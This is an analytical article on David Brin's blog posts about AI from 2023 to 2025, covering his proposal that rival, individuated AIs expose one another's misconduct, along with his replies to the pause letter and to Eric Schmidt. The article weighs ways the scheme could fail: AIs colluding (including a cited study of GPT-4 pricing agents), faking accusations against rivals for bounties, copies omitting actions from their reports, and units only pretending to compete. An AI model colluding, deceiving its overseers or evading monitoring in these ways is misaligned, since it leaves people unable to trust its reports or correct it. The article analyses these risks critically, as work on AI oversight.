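# David Brin's blog posts on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

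## The blog, its author and the ideas Brin brought to the ChatGPT debate

David Brin is an American physicist and science fiction novelist who was writing about artificial intelligence (AI) on his blog, Contrary Brin, well before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. His novels have won several Hugo and Nebula awards, science fiction's best-known prizes, and Kevin Costner made one of them, *The Postman*, into a film in 1997. Brin also wrote *Foundation's Triumph*, which ties together Isaac Asimov's fictional universe, where robots obey built-in laws. Outside fiction, he is known mainly for *The Transparent Society* (1998), a book about surveillance and privacy that won the American Library Association's Freedom of Speech Award, according to his website. He has worked with NASA, and he speaks and consults on technology.

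The blog dates from 2004, according to Brin's web page for *AiLIEN MINDS*, his 2026 book on AI. It covers American politics, space, new novels and the history of despotism, as well as AI. In the posts from 2023 to 2025, Brin repeatedly proposes that powerful AI systems should be separate rivals with reasons to watch and expose one another. Most of the ideas behind this proposal are older than ChatGPT, and some have little to do with computers.

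### The shape of a post

A typical AI post is a string of links with comments, under short headings set between pairs of equals signs. *Macro-Consciousness* (29 October 2025) opens with the question of whether the Earth could develop a mind. It moves on to a podcast by the investor Reid Hoffman and to how two of Brin's novels handled the theme. Brin then recounts how someone asked a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue it, to write in his manner. He found its ideas almost satisfactory and its prose far below his standard. The post closes with news of a science fiction convention and of Brin's books. A post of 7 July 2023 goes from brain-scanner research to old films and then to a reader's remark about competition among AIs.

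Other posts discuss one text at greater length. *The AI dilemma continues* (2025), the second of a pair, discusses an essay by John Last in the magazine *Noema* on language without a mind. Brin quotes the essay, agrees with much of it, and brings up his own story "Stones of Significance", in which people and machines merge happily and still face moral dilemmas.

Brin repeats passages across his posts, sometimes nearly word for word. He admitted this in May 2023 and attributed it to the way he builds his posts. Two years later, a reader suggested that an AI could write the blog without anyone noticing. Brin replied, in the comments under *Science as the ultimate accountability process* (2025), that he would keep repeating some of his themes until they caught on or somebody refuted them. His repetition of a claim therefore shows persistence but adds no support for it.

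The comment threads are long (the post of 13 April 2023 drew more than 200 comments), and Brin takes part in them. In April 2025 a reader called C-plus objected that he was solving the wrong problem, arguing that who profits when software replaces employees matters sooner than whether machines become conscious. Brin praised the contribution, posted a two-part comment on Karl Marx, and invited readers to send summaries of their own that he might reuse. He does reuse readers' writing; *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox* (2023), for example, quotes a regular commenter, Paradoctor, at length. In *Missing contexts for AI* (2025), Brin announced that he would post pieces of his unfinished AI book so that readers could criticise them.

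### Reciprocal accountability

Brin's central term is reciprocal accountability, in which rivals of similar power watch one another under common rules and speak up about what they find. He explains the reasoning most carefully in *AI and consciousness* (2025). He argues that everyone is deluded to some degree and mistakes impressions for facts. But people seldom share exactly the same delusions, so they can often see each other's errors while missing their own. Rulers in most societies silenced the critics who might have corrected them, and governed badly as a result. In Brin's account, the Enlightenment's great innovation was to combine flatter social ranks with free speech, so that kings and owners could no longer escape criticism. People then discovered both mistakes and opportunities faster.

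Brin calls the societies that work this way the Enlightenment Experiment. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, a post from mid-2023, he names five arenas in which they use the method: science, markets, democracy, courts and sports. In all five, people compete under rules meant to stop the contest from turning into plunder.

Courts are the clearest example of the mechanism. A defendant usually cannot tell whether a prosecutor is bending a precedent. A rule against misleading arguments helps only a little, since a clever prosecutor will interpret it to suit the case. So the defendant hires someone with the same training, whose fee and reputation depend on spotting the flaw and explaining it to the people who decide. Brin came to this example partly through fiction. While finishing Asimov's story, he concluded that intelligent beings who live under built-in laws become lawyers and look for loopholes, and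 that only other lawyers can keep up with them. Besides rivalry, the method needs someone to enforce the rules and settle the dispute. The two sides also need comparable means, or the richer one can win with the worse case.

Science is Brin's favourite arena. In the 25 May 2025 post he concedes that scientists deceive themselves and occasionally lie, like anyone else. Their training teaches them to say "I might be wrong", and statistical checks help, but he gives most of the credit to competitiveness, because scientists enjoy catching each other out. Brin was responding to an essay by Chris Said, who argues that fraud in highly cited research misdirects other scientists' work and can delay treatments for serious diseases. Said wants to pay whistleblowers. Brin likes the idea of cash prizes but thinks Said exaggerates the problem, and he points out that scientists themselves exposed the frauds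 in question. That reply is fair, but it does not address the delay, which is Said's main complaint, and Brin admits elsewhere in the post that criticism sometimes comes too late.

Brin argues that market competition needs steady political maintenance. In his February 2023 post on Asimov and Marx, he writes that capitalism can stay open and competitive or slide back into rule by heirs and cheats, and that the second path is the more familiar one. His example of successful maintenance is Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms that followed, which he says gave workers a large share of the wealth and let their children compete with the children of the rich. Marx had not expected owners to read his predictions and act to prevent them from coming true. Brin also adopts Paradoctor's point that once the reforms had worked, the owners stopped fearing revolution and let the reforms decay.

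Brin's history is imprecise. He writes of 6,000 years of "feudalism", applying the word to almost any hierarchy of inherited power, though historians use it much more narrowly. He says 99 percent of societies were like this without showing how he counted. He gives the Experiment's age as 200, 240 or 250 years in different posts, and his 25 May post places Pericles, whom he credits with an early version of the idea, at around 300 BCE, more than a century after Pericles died. These slips do little to weaken his core claim that open criticism catches errors that closed hierarchies leave uncorrected, but they are a reason to treat his regular phrase "the only thing that ever worked" as advocacy.

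### From cameras to machines

Brin developed the idea in the 1990s, when people worried about cameras and databases. Many defenders of privacy wanted to restrict what governments and companies could see. In *The Transparent Society*, Brin argued that hiding would fail because surveillance tools would keep getting cheaper and better. He thought citizens would do better to insist on watching the powerful in return, so they could catch abuses, including abuses of their own privacy.

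He restated the argument in March 2024, in a post on the futility of hiding that now shares a page with *Contemplating life* (2024). He was responding to news that researchers could pull human DNA from the air. People shed DNA in flakes of skin wherever they go, Brin writes, so keeping it secret is hopeless, and the better protection is to expose anyone who misuses it. He then reimagines George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, arguing that the story would come out very differently if the common people could watch every member of the Party as closely as the Party watches them. He also sees a danger in his own remedy, because when everyone watches everyone, a conformist majority can use what it sees to bully dissenters and eccentrics. He gives China's "social credit" system as an example.

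In the chapter "The End of Photography as Proof of Anything at All" of the 1998 book, Brin discussed fakes that nobody could tell from real pictures. When image generators made the question urgent in 2023, Brin went back to that chapter and gave the same answer in new terms: however well some AIs learn to lie, others about as clever could have an incentive to tell on them. In 1998 citizens were to do the watching, but in the posts on AI Brin thinks that people will be too slow to follow what the machines do, so other machines have to watch on their behalf.

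### Brin on AI before 2023

Brin had applied the idea to AI years before ChatGPT. In an undated essay that treats 2016 and 2017 as the present, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he sorts the field into six routes:

- systems that rest on logic, algorithms and stored knowledge
- neural networks and programs that evolve or learn from rewards
- intelligence that emerges by surprise when simpler systems combine
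- copies of the human brain
- drugs, implants and other aids that boost human or animal minds
- robots that grow up in human families

Today's language models belong to the second route. Brin favored the last, because a long childhood among adults is the only process known to have produced human-level minds. He added that parents have raised children tougher and smarter than themselves for a very long time, and the children rarely turn on them. He was most suspicious of Wall Street's automated trading programs, which firms build in secret, out of reach of scientific criticism, and for aims he described as predatory and insatiable. He repeated that charge in 2023. He already proposed reciprocal accountability as the remedy for most of the dangers he foresaw, with diverse types of machines competing fairly and openly and holding each other to account.

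In the essay, Brin also suggested that robots could learn to influence human emotions long before they had any awareness of their own. In a 2017 talk at IBM's World of Watson conference, he developed this idea into a forecast that a "robot empathy crisis" would arrive in about five years, as people began to demand rights for machines that seem to feel, whether or not they do. In *Danger, the skAI is falling!* (April 2023), he counted the forecast as correct to the year, though that judgment depends a good deal on how one defines a crisis.

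Brin's *Central Control over AI... and everything else*, dated 9 June 2018, came a year after the IBM talk, and he still linked to it in 2023 and 2024. It responds to Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who had argued in the *Washington Post* that AI would concentrate wealth, destroy jobs and perhaps endanger humanity, and that only a socialist state could manage it. Brin accepts all three dangers but rejects socialist control as the solution. He replies that small ruling castes crush criticism, so a party with superb computers would still act on its own delusions. Soviet planners could build dams and steelworks in the 1930s but later could not make a refrigerator that anyone wanted, and he expects planners with AI to reach a limit too. He also objects that if the AI became cleverer than the party, it would have a ready-made pyramid of unquestioned power to take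 over.

Brin wanted power split into parts that hold each other to account, instead of central control. He also wanted an international treaty requiring owners to declare what they own, including algorithms. Nobody could hide behind more than two layers of shell companies. A lawyer who comments as donzelion objected that billionaires already disclose their assets in order to borrow against them, but hide what they intend to do. The objection also applies to AI, since a register of owners would not reveal what a system is for.

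In June 2022 Brin wrote an opinion piece for *Newsweek* about "empathy bots", programs that feign awareness, and argued that people's reactions to them reveal more about human nature than about the programs. In February 2023 he said a *Newsweek* piece of his was about ChatGPT and similar bots arriving "exactly on-schedule". The subject suggests that this was the same piece, which he wrote five months before ChatGPT came out. A longer article of his, published in 2022 in the literary journal *Neohelicon*, surveys types of AI and the ways experts hope to reach a "soft landing", a future in which people and machines live together without disaster. He reposted it in two parts as "Essential Questions about Artificial Intelligence" and still stood by it in April 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared.

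Brin had settled on his remedy before the public argument over ChatGPT began, so he can't fairly be accused of following a fashion. But he also chose it before anyone knew how language models would behave, and had to fit the models to it afterwards.

### The posts of 2023 to 2025

| Date | Post | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | Science Fiction roundup | Book and film news, with the claim that empathy bots came on schedule |
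| 13 April 2023 | Danger, the skAI is falling! | Attack on the petition for a six-month pause in AI training; first sketch of a "soul kernel" to give each AI a fixed identity |
| 14 May 2023 | The AI saga continues | Three common assumptions about the form AI will take; why built-in laws fail |
| Mid-2023 | Ah, the Unabomber | Competition as the neglected partner of collaboration; the five arenas |
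| 7 July 2023 | Post on brain research and AI | Brain-reading experiments, then competition among AIs |
| 4 March 2024 | The futility of hiding | Surveillance, Orwell, and a conference in Panama on beneficial AI |
| 24 August 2024 | Contemplating life - and love - with AI | Reply to an interview with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google |
| 27 April 2025 | The AI dilemma continues, part 2 | Language without a mind; AIs as children to raise |
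| 17 May 2025 | AI and consciousness | Seven-step case for rival AIs; reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone |
| 25 May 2025 | Science as the ultimate accountability process | Whistleblower rewards; a comparison of AI output with dreams |
| 3 July 2025 | Missing contexts for AI | Language-model errors and human mental damage |
| 29 October 2025 | Macro-Consciousness | Planetary minds and short items on AI |

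Brin wrote more on AI in these years than the table lists; the May 2023 and April 2025 posts both follow up earlier ones. Some pieces are hard to date. "The only way out of the 'AI dilemma'" is a heading in the Unabomber post, but Brin refers to a piece of almost the same name in the notes to his post of 13 April 2023. A version therefore probably existed by that spring, unless he added the note later. *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, which the magazine *Amazing Stories* reposted, must be later than the March 2023 petition, because Brin complains in it about inventors who call for a moratorium.

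## The repeated argument: separate AIs that keep each other in check

Brin begins his case for rivalry among AIs, in his post of 14 May 2023, by complaining that experts discuss AI in generalities and skip the basic question of what form it will take. He thinks nearly all of them assume one of three answers, and sometimes all three in the same paragraph: companies or governments will own the AIs, the AIs will copy themselves without limit, or they will merge into a single ruler like Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Brin calls these answers "formats" and expects each to lead to disaster.

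### Three formats

Brin thinks ownership of AIs would make the people at the top of a few companies and states vastly more powerful. He argues in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (7 July 2023) that it would also rule out rivalry among the AIs themselves. Unlimited copying leaves no "self" that anyone could hold responsible. A merged AI would have no equal to correct it, and *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026) predicts that such a ruler would be stable but sterile, repeating the errors of kings. In May 2023 Brin also passed on a question from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, about how anyone could imagine giving citizenship or a vote to an AI in any of these forms.

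The wording of the three formats has changed over time:

| Post | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2023 | Governments or giant companies control the AIs they made | AIs spread and copy themselves everywhere | AIs merge and dominate the world |
| 7 July 2023 | A corporate slave | An invasive, ever-growing blob | A single Skynet |
| 24 August 2024 | Companies and agencies, as feudal lords, control their AIs | Government, as king, regulates them | AIs copy themselves out of control, then clog the web or merge into Skynet |
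| 17 May 2025 | A murderous Skynet | Corporate and national titans forever at war | Swarming blobs |

The August 2024 list of forms AI could take differs from the others because it includes regulation, which is a way of controlling AIs of any form. To make room for it, Brin combines copying and merging into one item. Including regulation also creates a problem for his argument, because his own remedy needs someone to set and enforce rules. By May 2025 he had returned to the original three forms.

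His claim that owned AIs cannot be rivals is doubtful too. A company could profit by having its AI expose a flaw in a competitor's. In the notes to his April 2023 post, Brin's own examples of successful rivalry include corporation against corporation and lawyer against lawyer, and lawyers work for whoever pays them. John Viril, a commenter on the January 2026 post, pointed out that the flat, competitive economies Brin admires consist largely of businesses with strict internal hierarchies. Ownership is more dangerous when there are very few owners, or when they agree to leave each other alone.

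### The case against Eric Schmidt

Brin's most detailed attempt to show someone using the three formats is his August 2024 reading of an interview with Eric Schmidt. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance* (May 2024), Nathan Gardels asked Schmidt whether governments should regulate AI before it reached a dangerous level. Schmidt replied that governments were mostly doing the right thing, and that well-run Western companies with shareholders and a fear of lawsuits would be fine. He also expected millions of AI agents, which he described as language models that can learn something new, and he wanted limits on the spread of the most powerful systems. Brin found all three formats in these answers, in their 2024 wording: trust the lords, trust the king, and watch the copies multiply. He also saw a contradiction between predicting millions of agents and asking for limits on proliferation.

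Schmidt does not contradict himself in the interview, because he was talking about two kinds of system. He expected a small number of extremely powerful computers, which governments would keep on army bases behind barbed wire, and many weaker systems that anyone could use. The sentence about proliferation that Brin quotes applies only to "these more powerful systems". Schmidt also did not treat a merger of agents as inevitable. He said agents would combine to solve problems, but suggested shutting them down if they began to communicate in ways people could not understand.

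Brin is right that Schmidt put a good deal of trust in companies and regulators, but wrong that Schmidt showed no interest in methods of accountability. When Gardels asked whether companies would be open enough for outsiders to check them, Schmidt answered that "you'll end up with AI checking AI", because the job is too hard for people alone. He wanted private firms to do the verifying. He also proposed that the United States and China tell each other before training anything completely new. Brin left all of this out. He also mocked Schmidt's faith in lawsuits, although courts are one of Brin's own five arenas. The two still disagree about what kind of AI should do the checking. Schmidt would have verification firms use AIs as tools, while Brin wants AIs with interests of their own at stake.

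### Why not build in good behavior?

A more obvious remedy is to program AIs to behave well. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Brin doubts that real laws of this sort would appear, because no company has an incentive to pay for embedding them deeply and checking that every system follows them. He also points to history, saying that priests and gurus preached ethics for thousands of years and mostly affected people who were already inclined to be good.

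His main objection is that clever beings bound by laws become lawyers, a lesson he took from finishing Asimov's story. A second danger is that a machine can ruin lives by sincerely following a badly written rule. Brin raised this in the comments in July 2023, when he mentioned Jack Williamson's humanoids, robots that take their duty to protect people far too earnestly.

A lawyer looks for loopholes because a client wants something the law forbids. Brin's comparison assumes that an AI would also have aims that its rules obstruct, but he doesn't explain where those aims come from. If training shaped an AI's aims, it might have much less reason to look for loopholes. His argument works better as a warning against relying on rules alone than as proof of his claim, in the Unabomber post, that programmed ethics cannot work "even a little". The argument also applies to his own scheme, since a contest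 has rules and clever contestants will look for loopholes in those too.

### Individuation, step by step

Brin's alternative is a fourth format, individuation, in which each powerful AI is a separate entity that others can identify. He argued for it in the 2023 *WIRED* essay "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else". In the July post, he sums up the essay as demanding that the most powerful AIs be able to say "I am me". By "soul" he means individuality that makes an AI answerable for what it does. He doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

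The mechanics are clearest in the notes to the Brin post of April 2023, with later steps from July:

1. Each top-level AI gets a "soul kernel", a reserved piece of memory in a particular, physically identified computer. The rest of the AI can run anywhere.
2. The AI regularly stores summaries there of what it has experienced, what it has done and what its motives were. It consults them wherever it is working.
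3. From time to time somebody calls the AI in, "like a distracted person summoned home for dinner". For a while it may run only in a defined space. There it compares itself with its copies and decides which versions to keep and which to absorb.
4. AIs that expose a rival's misconduct earn memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world.
5. An AI that grows more capable and behaves well may reproduce, either by dividing or by mixing its traits with another's. The offspring must be small enough to keep the competition fair. Brin admits that this step "could be tricky".

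The third step resembles Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send out short-lived copies of themselves and take back the copies' memories. He adds that a limited number of individuated AIs might one day become citizens. In a post about his book, Brin (2026) proposes that only the topmost AIs should earn the right to call themselves "I".

In a July 2023 comment, Brin argued that people will keep their influence because they will control mines, factories and electricity grids for a long time, so AIs will compete for human favor by informing on each other's schemes. In the May 2025 version, the rival AIs must also explain the moral choices that people still have to make.

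### When would informing pay?

Brin never puts numbers on the rewards, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose one AI discovers that another is secretly diverting computing time. The cheat offers it 40 units of processing to keep quiet, and the authorities offer 50 units for proof. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20 percent chance that someone else exposes the scheme, in which case it gets nothing and is fined 100 units.

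If the bribe comes only once, silence is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 units on average. Informing is worth 50, so the AI informs.

Suppose the bribe comes every month until somebody exposes the scheme, with the same 20 percent risk each month. The value of staying silent, V, is then given by V = 0.8 × (40 + V) − 0.2 × 100, so V = 60, which is more than the reward for informing. But if the monthly risk rises to 30 percent, V falls to about −7 and informing is much the better choice.

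| Bribe | Chance that another AI informs | Value of silence | Value of informing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 20 percent | 12 | 50 |
| Every month | 20 percent each month | 60 | 50 |
| Every month | 30 percent each month | about −7 | 50 |

Each AI's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Staying silent is risky when other AIs commonly inform and safe when they don't, so either pattern reinforces itself. The scheme could settle into either one, but Brin describes only the good outcome, in which AIs inform.

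Bounties also give AIs a reason to lie. If an AI earns 50 units when people believe a false accusation and loses 100 when they don't, it gains on average whenever they believe it more than two times in three. In the July thread, Brin wrote that a brilliant AI might fake a plot by its rival and "save" humanity from it. He could not promise that this would fail, but he asked why an AI that pretends to take care of people, by actually taking care of them, would ever stop. One answer is that it would stop once it no longer needed human approval. Bounties also depend on people to judge the accusations, and Brin thinks people will be too slow to follow the machines.

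### Copies, conspiracies and missing papers

Identity is harder to establish for software than for people because a company can run the same trained model in thousands of conversations at once, and each can go in a different direction. Brin's answer is to recall the copies regularly to the kernel, where they compare and consolidate. This would fail if a copy didn't return or if a summary omitted a crucial action. To detect that, somebody would need independent records to compare with the AI's own.

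An identity can be useful even if it is partly a legal invention. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. Societies could use it, for example, to create an "individual" that others can sanction when an AI makes contracts. On this view, nobody has to discover where an AI's true self begins. But the sanction must matter to the AI or to somebody who can change how it behaves.

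In July 2023, Larry Hart, a regular commenter, asked Brin what motivates an AI. He doubted that extra resources would tempt one unless somebody had programmed it to want them, in which case "we're talking Laws of Robotics" again. Brin replied that the motive doesn't matter. If the reward is reproduction, and everyone refuses to deal with AIs that lack identification, the AIs that comply will multiply. This answers Hart's objection, because selection can work on things that want nothing. But it takes many generations under firm human control, and it favors whatever earns the reward, which could include merely appearing honest.

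Brin has less to offer on collusion. A reader quoted his response to people who expect clever machines to conspire: "Because that's what YOU would do, if given a chance?" The retort doesn't show that machines would act differently. In the same thread, Michael C. Rush posted criticisms of Brin's argument written by a chatbot, Pi. Brin missed the explanation at the top and answered them at length as if Rush had written them, though near the end he asked whether anyone else "just sniff[ed] a robot". He answered the chatbot's questions about AIs that resist monitoring and an arms race between rivals by saying that human societies face clever cheats too and have slowly become better at stopping them.

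By January 2026 he was more cautious, writing that AIs can split into independent units whenever they like but may find it hard to keep those units "truly and sincerely" competing. This concedes much of the objection, since units that only pretend to compete would give people false confidence.

Economists have found that language models can collude without instructions to do so. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. The simulation included no bounty for exposing other agents, so it doesn't test Brin's remedy, but it undercuts his suggestion that only a suspicious human would expect machines to conspire.

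Brin relies on shunning to enforce registration. People and registered AIs would refuse to do business with an AI that has no identification. Shunning needs no world government, and it could work while registered parties control most of the resources. But an unregistered AI needs only a few customers, and anyone can run a downloadable model on private machines. Brin dismisses a pause in AI research partly because secret laboratories would ignore it, but they could ignore his register just as easily.

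### Does nobody else discuss this?

Brin insists that others overlook his idea. In March 2024 he wrote that it is "never, ever, and I mean ever discussed", and in January 2026 that not one leading figure in AI seems to have considered it. He was more careful in April 2023, when he wrote that "a few (very few)" people had thought about separate, accountable AIs and named Guy Huntington, who had written about registering robots and software bots.

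The idea of AIs checking AIs is considerably older than these posts. By about 2009 Brin had already written about diverse great minds holding each other to account under civil rules. *Mind Children*, a Foresight Institute blog post that quotes him with approval, says that neither its author nor Brin was the first to hold this view. It credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book of the same name came out in 1988. The idea also had critics by about 2009. Michael Anissimov objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join society, because human social feeling took millions of years to evolve and an AI would lack it unless someone deliberately built it in. The Foresight writer answered that the plan relies on the advantages of belonging to civilization, which a rational AI could not refuse. That answer holds only while the AI can get more from civilization than it could take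 by force.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a closer parallel to Brin's idea. In their "AI safety via debate", two AIs argue before a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors. Brin recommended the same courtroom mechanism in his *WIRED* essay five years later. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of debate in 2024. Two language models that could read a text argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the text chose between them. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, against 60 percent without the debate. When weaker models acted as judges, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent.

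These results support Brin's hope that rivals can help a less informed judge, at least on questions with a known answer. But a single model can argue both sides of a debate, so AIs can check each other without soul kernels or separate identities. Brin's more distinctive contribution is to combine a lasting identity with rewards and limits on reproduction, so that an AI that cheats today can still be penalized later.

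## Replies to pause advocates, optimists and regulators

In his post of 13 April 2023, Brin answered two warnings about AI from the month before. One was *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group known for campaigning against the harms of social media. The other was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the early signatories, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* page now shows 31,810 signatories.

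Brin recommended the talk, with reservations. He liked its explanation of how one kind of program can treat pictures, sounds and brain scans as languages, and he shared the speakers' worry about convincing fakes. But he complained that they ignored history. He wrote that printing, radio and other technologies had also caused crises, and that societies had almost never got through them by renouncing the technology.

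Harris and Raskin say that any technology that confers power starts a race, which ends in tragedy unless the racers coordinate. Brin agrees about the race but thinks the same self-interest can solve the problem. The outcome depends largely on what companies are rewarded for. A company that wins customers by releasing its product first has a reason to skimp on testing. If it were rewarded for exposing a rival's flaws, it would test the rival's product hard. But somebody has to change the rewards, and that takes some of the coordination that Harris and Raskin wanted.

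Brin treats his opponents as more alike than they were. Harris and Raskin objected mainly to how companies were releasing AI to the public, and said they had not come to talk about an "AGI apocalypse". Brin also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among the pause petition's fervent participants, but Yudkowsky had refused to sign it, explaining in *Time* that it asked for too little. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an extract in Metro Silicon Valley from Brin's 2026 book, still counts Yudkowsky as an advocate and misdates the petition to early 2025.

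### The pause that worked

Brin concedes that one scientific moratorium succeeded. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Brin says the pause worked because of conditions he does not see in AI: the important laboratories were known, open and mature, their governments agreed, and practical safety measures were available before the pause began.

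Brin's account of the safety measures is only partly right. Biologists already had sealed cabinets and secure laboratories. But one of the main precautions, growing the DNA in bacteria too weak to survive outdoors, took shape largely at the conference, and researchers then had to breed the bacteria. A pause can therefore help produce the safety measures that he treats as a precondition.

Brin also overstates how many organizations the petition covered. He guessed that about fifty were competing to build large language models, but few of them could train anything beyond GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the target as "a very small pool of actors" and suggests defining it by the amount of computing used in a training run.

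Brin's argument about willingness is stronger. The biologists proposed to restrict their own work, and funders could enforce the rules because much of that work depended on public grants. The leading AI companies had investors to satisfy and had not asked for a pause.

Brin was wrong to say that none of the moratorium's supporters showed any interest in history. The Future of Life Institute cited Asilomar as its precedent on 31 March, two weeks before his post. The letter also cited other technologies that societies had held back, including human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. The record on gene editing is mixed. He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, secretly broke the norm against inheritable changes and announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

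### Who prevented nuclear war?

Brin accuses Harris of crediting humanity's survival to the United Nations and to international controls on nuclear weapons that "never existed". Brin instead credits the balance of power that the physicist Edward Teller recommended, and says Robert Oppenheimer's warnings and Leo Szilard's petitions had no practical effect.

The events of 1946 support him. The United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, an idea Oppenheimer had helped develop. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built enormous arsenals. Fear of retaliation probably did much to keep them from using those weapons.

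But controls came later. From 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency developed a system of inspections, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members without nuclear weapons to accept them. In the early 1990s the agency's inspectors checked that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. The Center for Humane Technology points to the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as the first to cut their arsenals. Under it, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today.

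Brin concedes much of the point near the end of his post, where he acknowledges that controls existed in treaties between sovereign states. These treaties also fit his philosophy better than Teller's balance does, because rivals of similar power inspected each other under common rules. Deterrence alone nearly failed in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported nonexistent American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

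Brin and Raskin agree about the value of frightening films. Brin thinks films such as *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* made the public demand care from the people who controlled nuclear weapons. Raskin has since called for an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war.

### Secret laboratories and trading firms

Brin's main practical objection to a pause is that some developers would ignore it. He imagines laboratories hidden in the Himalayas or the Gobi Desert and predicts that restrictions would drive talent to them. He cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who was hounded by American anti-communists, then went to China and helped build its missiles.

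The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The pause is safer because it is so limited, and the institute admitted that the wider cooperation it wanted would take longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who backed the petition, argued that the next language models would not be generally intelligent, so a rival could not use the pause to take over the world. Brin replied that a program able to persuade millions of people would give its owner power whether or not it could think. This is one of the best arguments in the post, because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

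The evidence on China is less clear than Brin suggests. In September 2021, a Chinese government committee called for AI to remain under human control, although the Carnegie Endowment (2024) says this was non-binding guidance from one ministry. Brin's own post quotes draft Chinese rules of April 2023 that required AI output to reflect "socialist core values". So Beijing was willing to restrain its companies, at least for political reasons. Whether it would have joined a pause is unknown, since no government proposed one to it.

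Brin considers Wall Street more dangerous than any foreign laboratory. He says about a dozen trading houses give their programs five basic drives that make the software feral, predatory, amoral, secretive and insatiable. He names no firm or program, and offers no evidence that trading software is close to becoming a general intelligence. The documented harm from automated trading is narrower, such as the "flash crash" of May 2010, which a large automated sell order helped set off and in which American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes.

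His suspicion of traders later gained some support. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used computers to trade, founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023, and DeepSeek's models soon competed with the best American ones. So a trading firm had the talent and chips to build powerful general-purpose AI. But DeepSeek let anyone download its models, which hardly fits the idea of a secret laboratory.

Trading programs also pose a problem for Brin's remedy, because they already compete fiercely for resources and he regards them as the worst AIs of all. If he is right, rivalry does little good unless rivals also gain by exposing each other's misconduct to someone who can act on it.

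### What happened after the letter

In May 2023 Brin called the moratorium "futile" and "counterproductive". No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months after signing the petition. Brin was right that the moratorium would fail, but since nobody paused, it is unknown whether a pause would have helped secret rivals.

The petition also asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm, and tracking of large computing systems. Some of these ideas advanced that autumn, though it is hard to say how much the petition contributed. CJR reported that President Biden issued an executive order on AI in the same week that Britain opened a safety summit at Bletchley Park. The order required companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favors regulation, told Scientific American that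 it was "really, really big", though not perfect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A 10 percent chance of extinction

Harris and Raskin opened their talk by claiming that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half its engineers give it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Without citing a study, Brin called the figure "bogus" and said a loaded question about Beanie Babies, a brand of stuffed toys, could produce the same result.

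The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. They contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, or 17 percent. Only 162 of them answered the question behind the claim, which was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent. Harris and Raskin reported the number correctly but left out disempowerment and described a small group of respondents as "AI researchers" in general.

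Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those they contacted, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Possible cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10 percent | 10 percent |
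| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5 percent |

The results give Brin some support. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet researchers asked the narrower question gave the higher number, so wording clearly matters. The plane comparison fails, though, because aircraft engineers can test planes, while these researchers were guessing. But the larger survey produced the same medians, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. The survey is poor evidence of the true risk but reasonable evidence that many researchers are worried, which Brin doesn't address in his joke.

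### Yudkowsky's book

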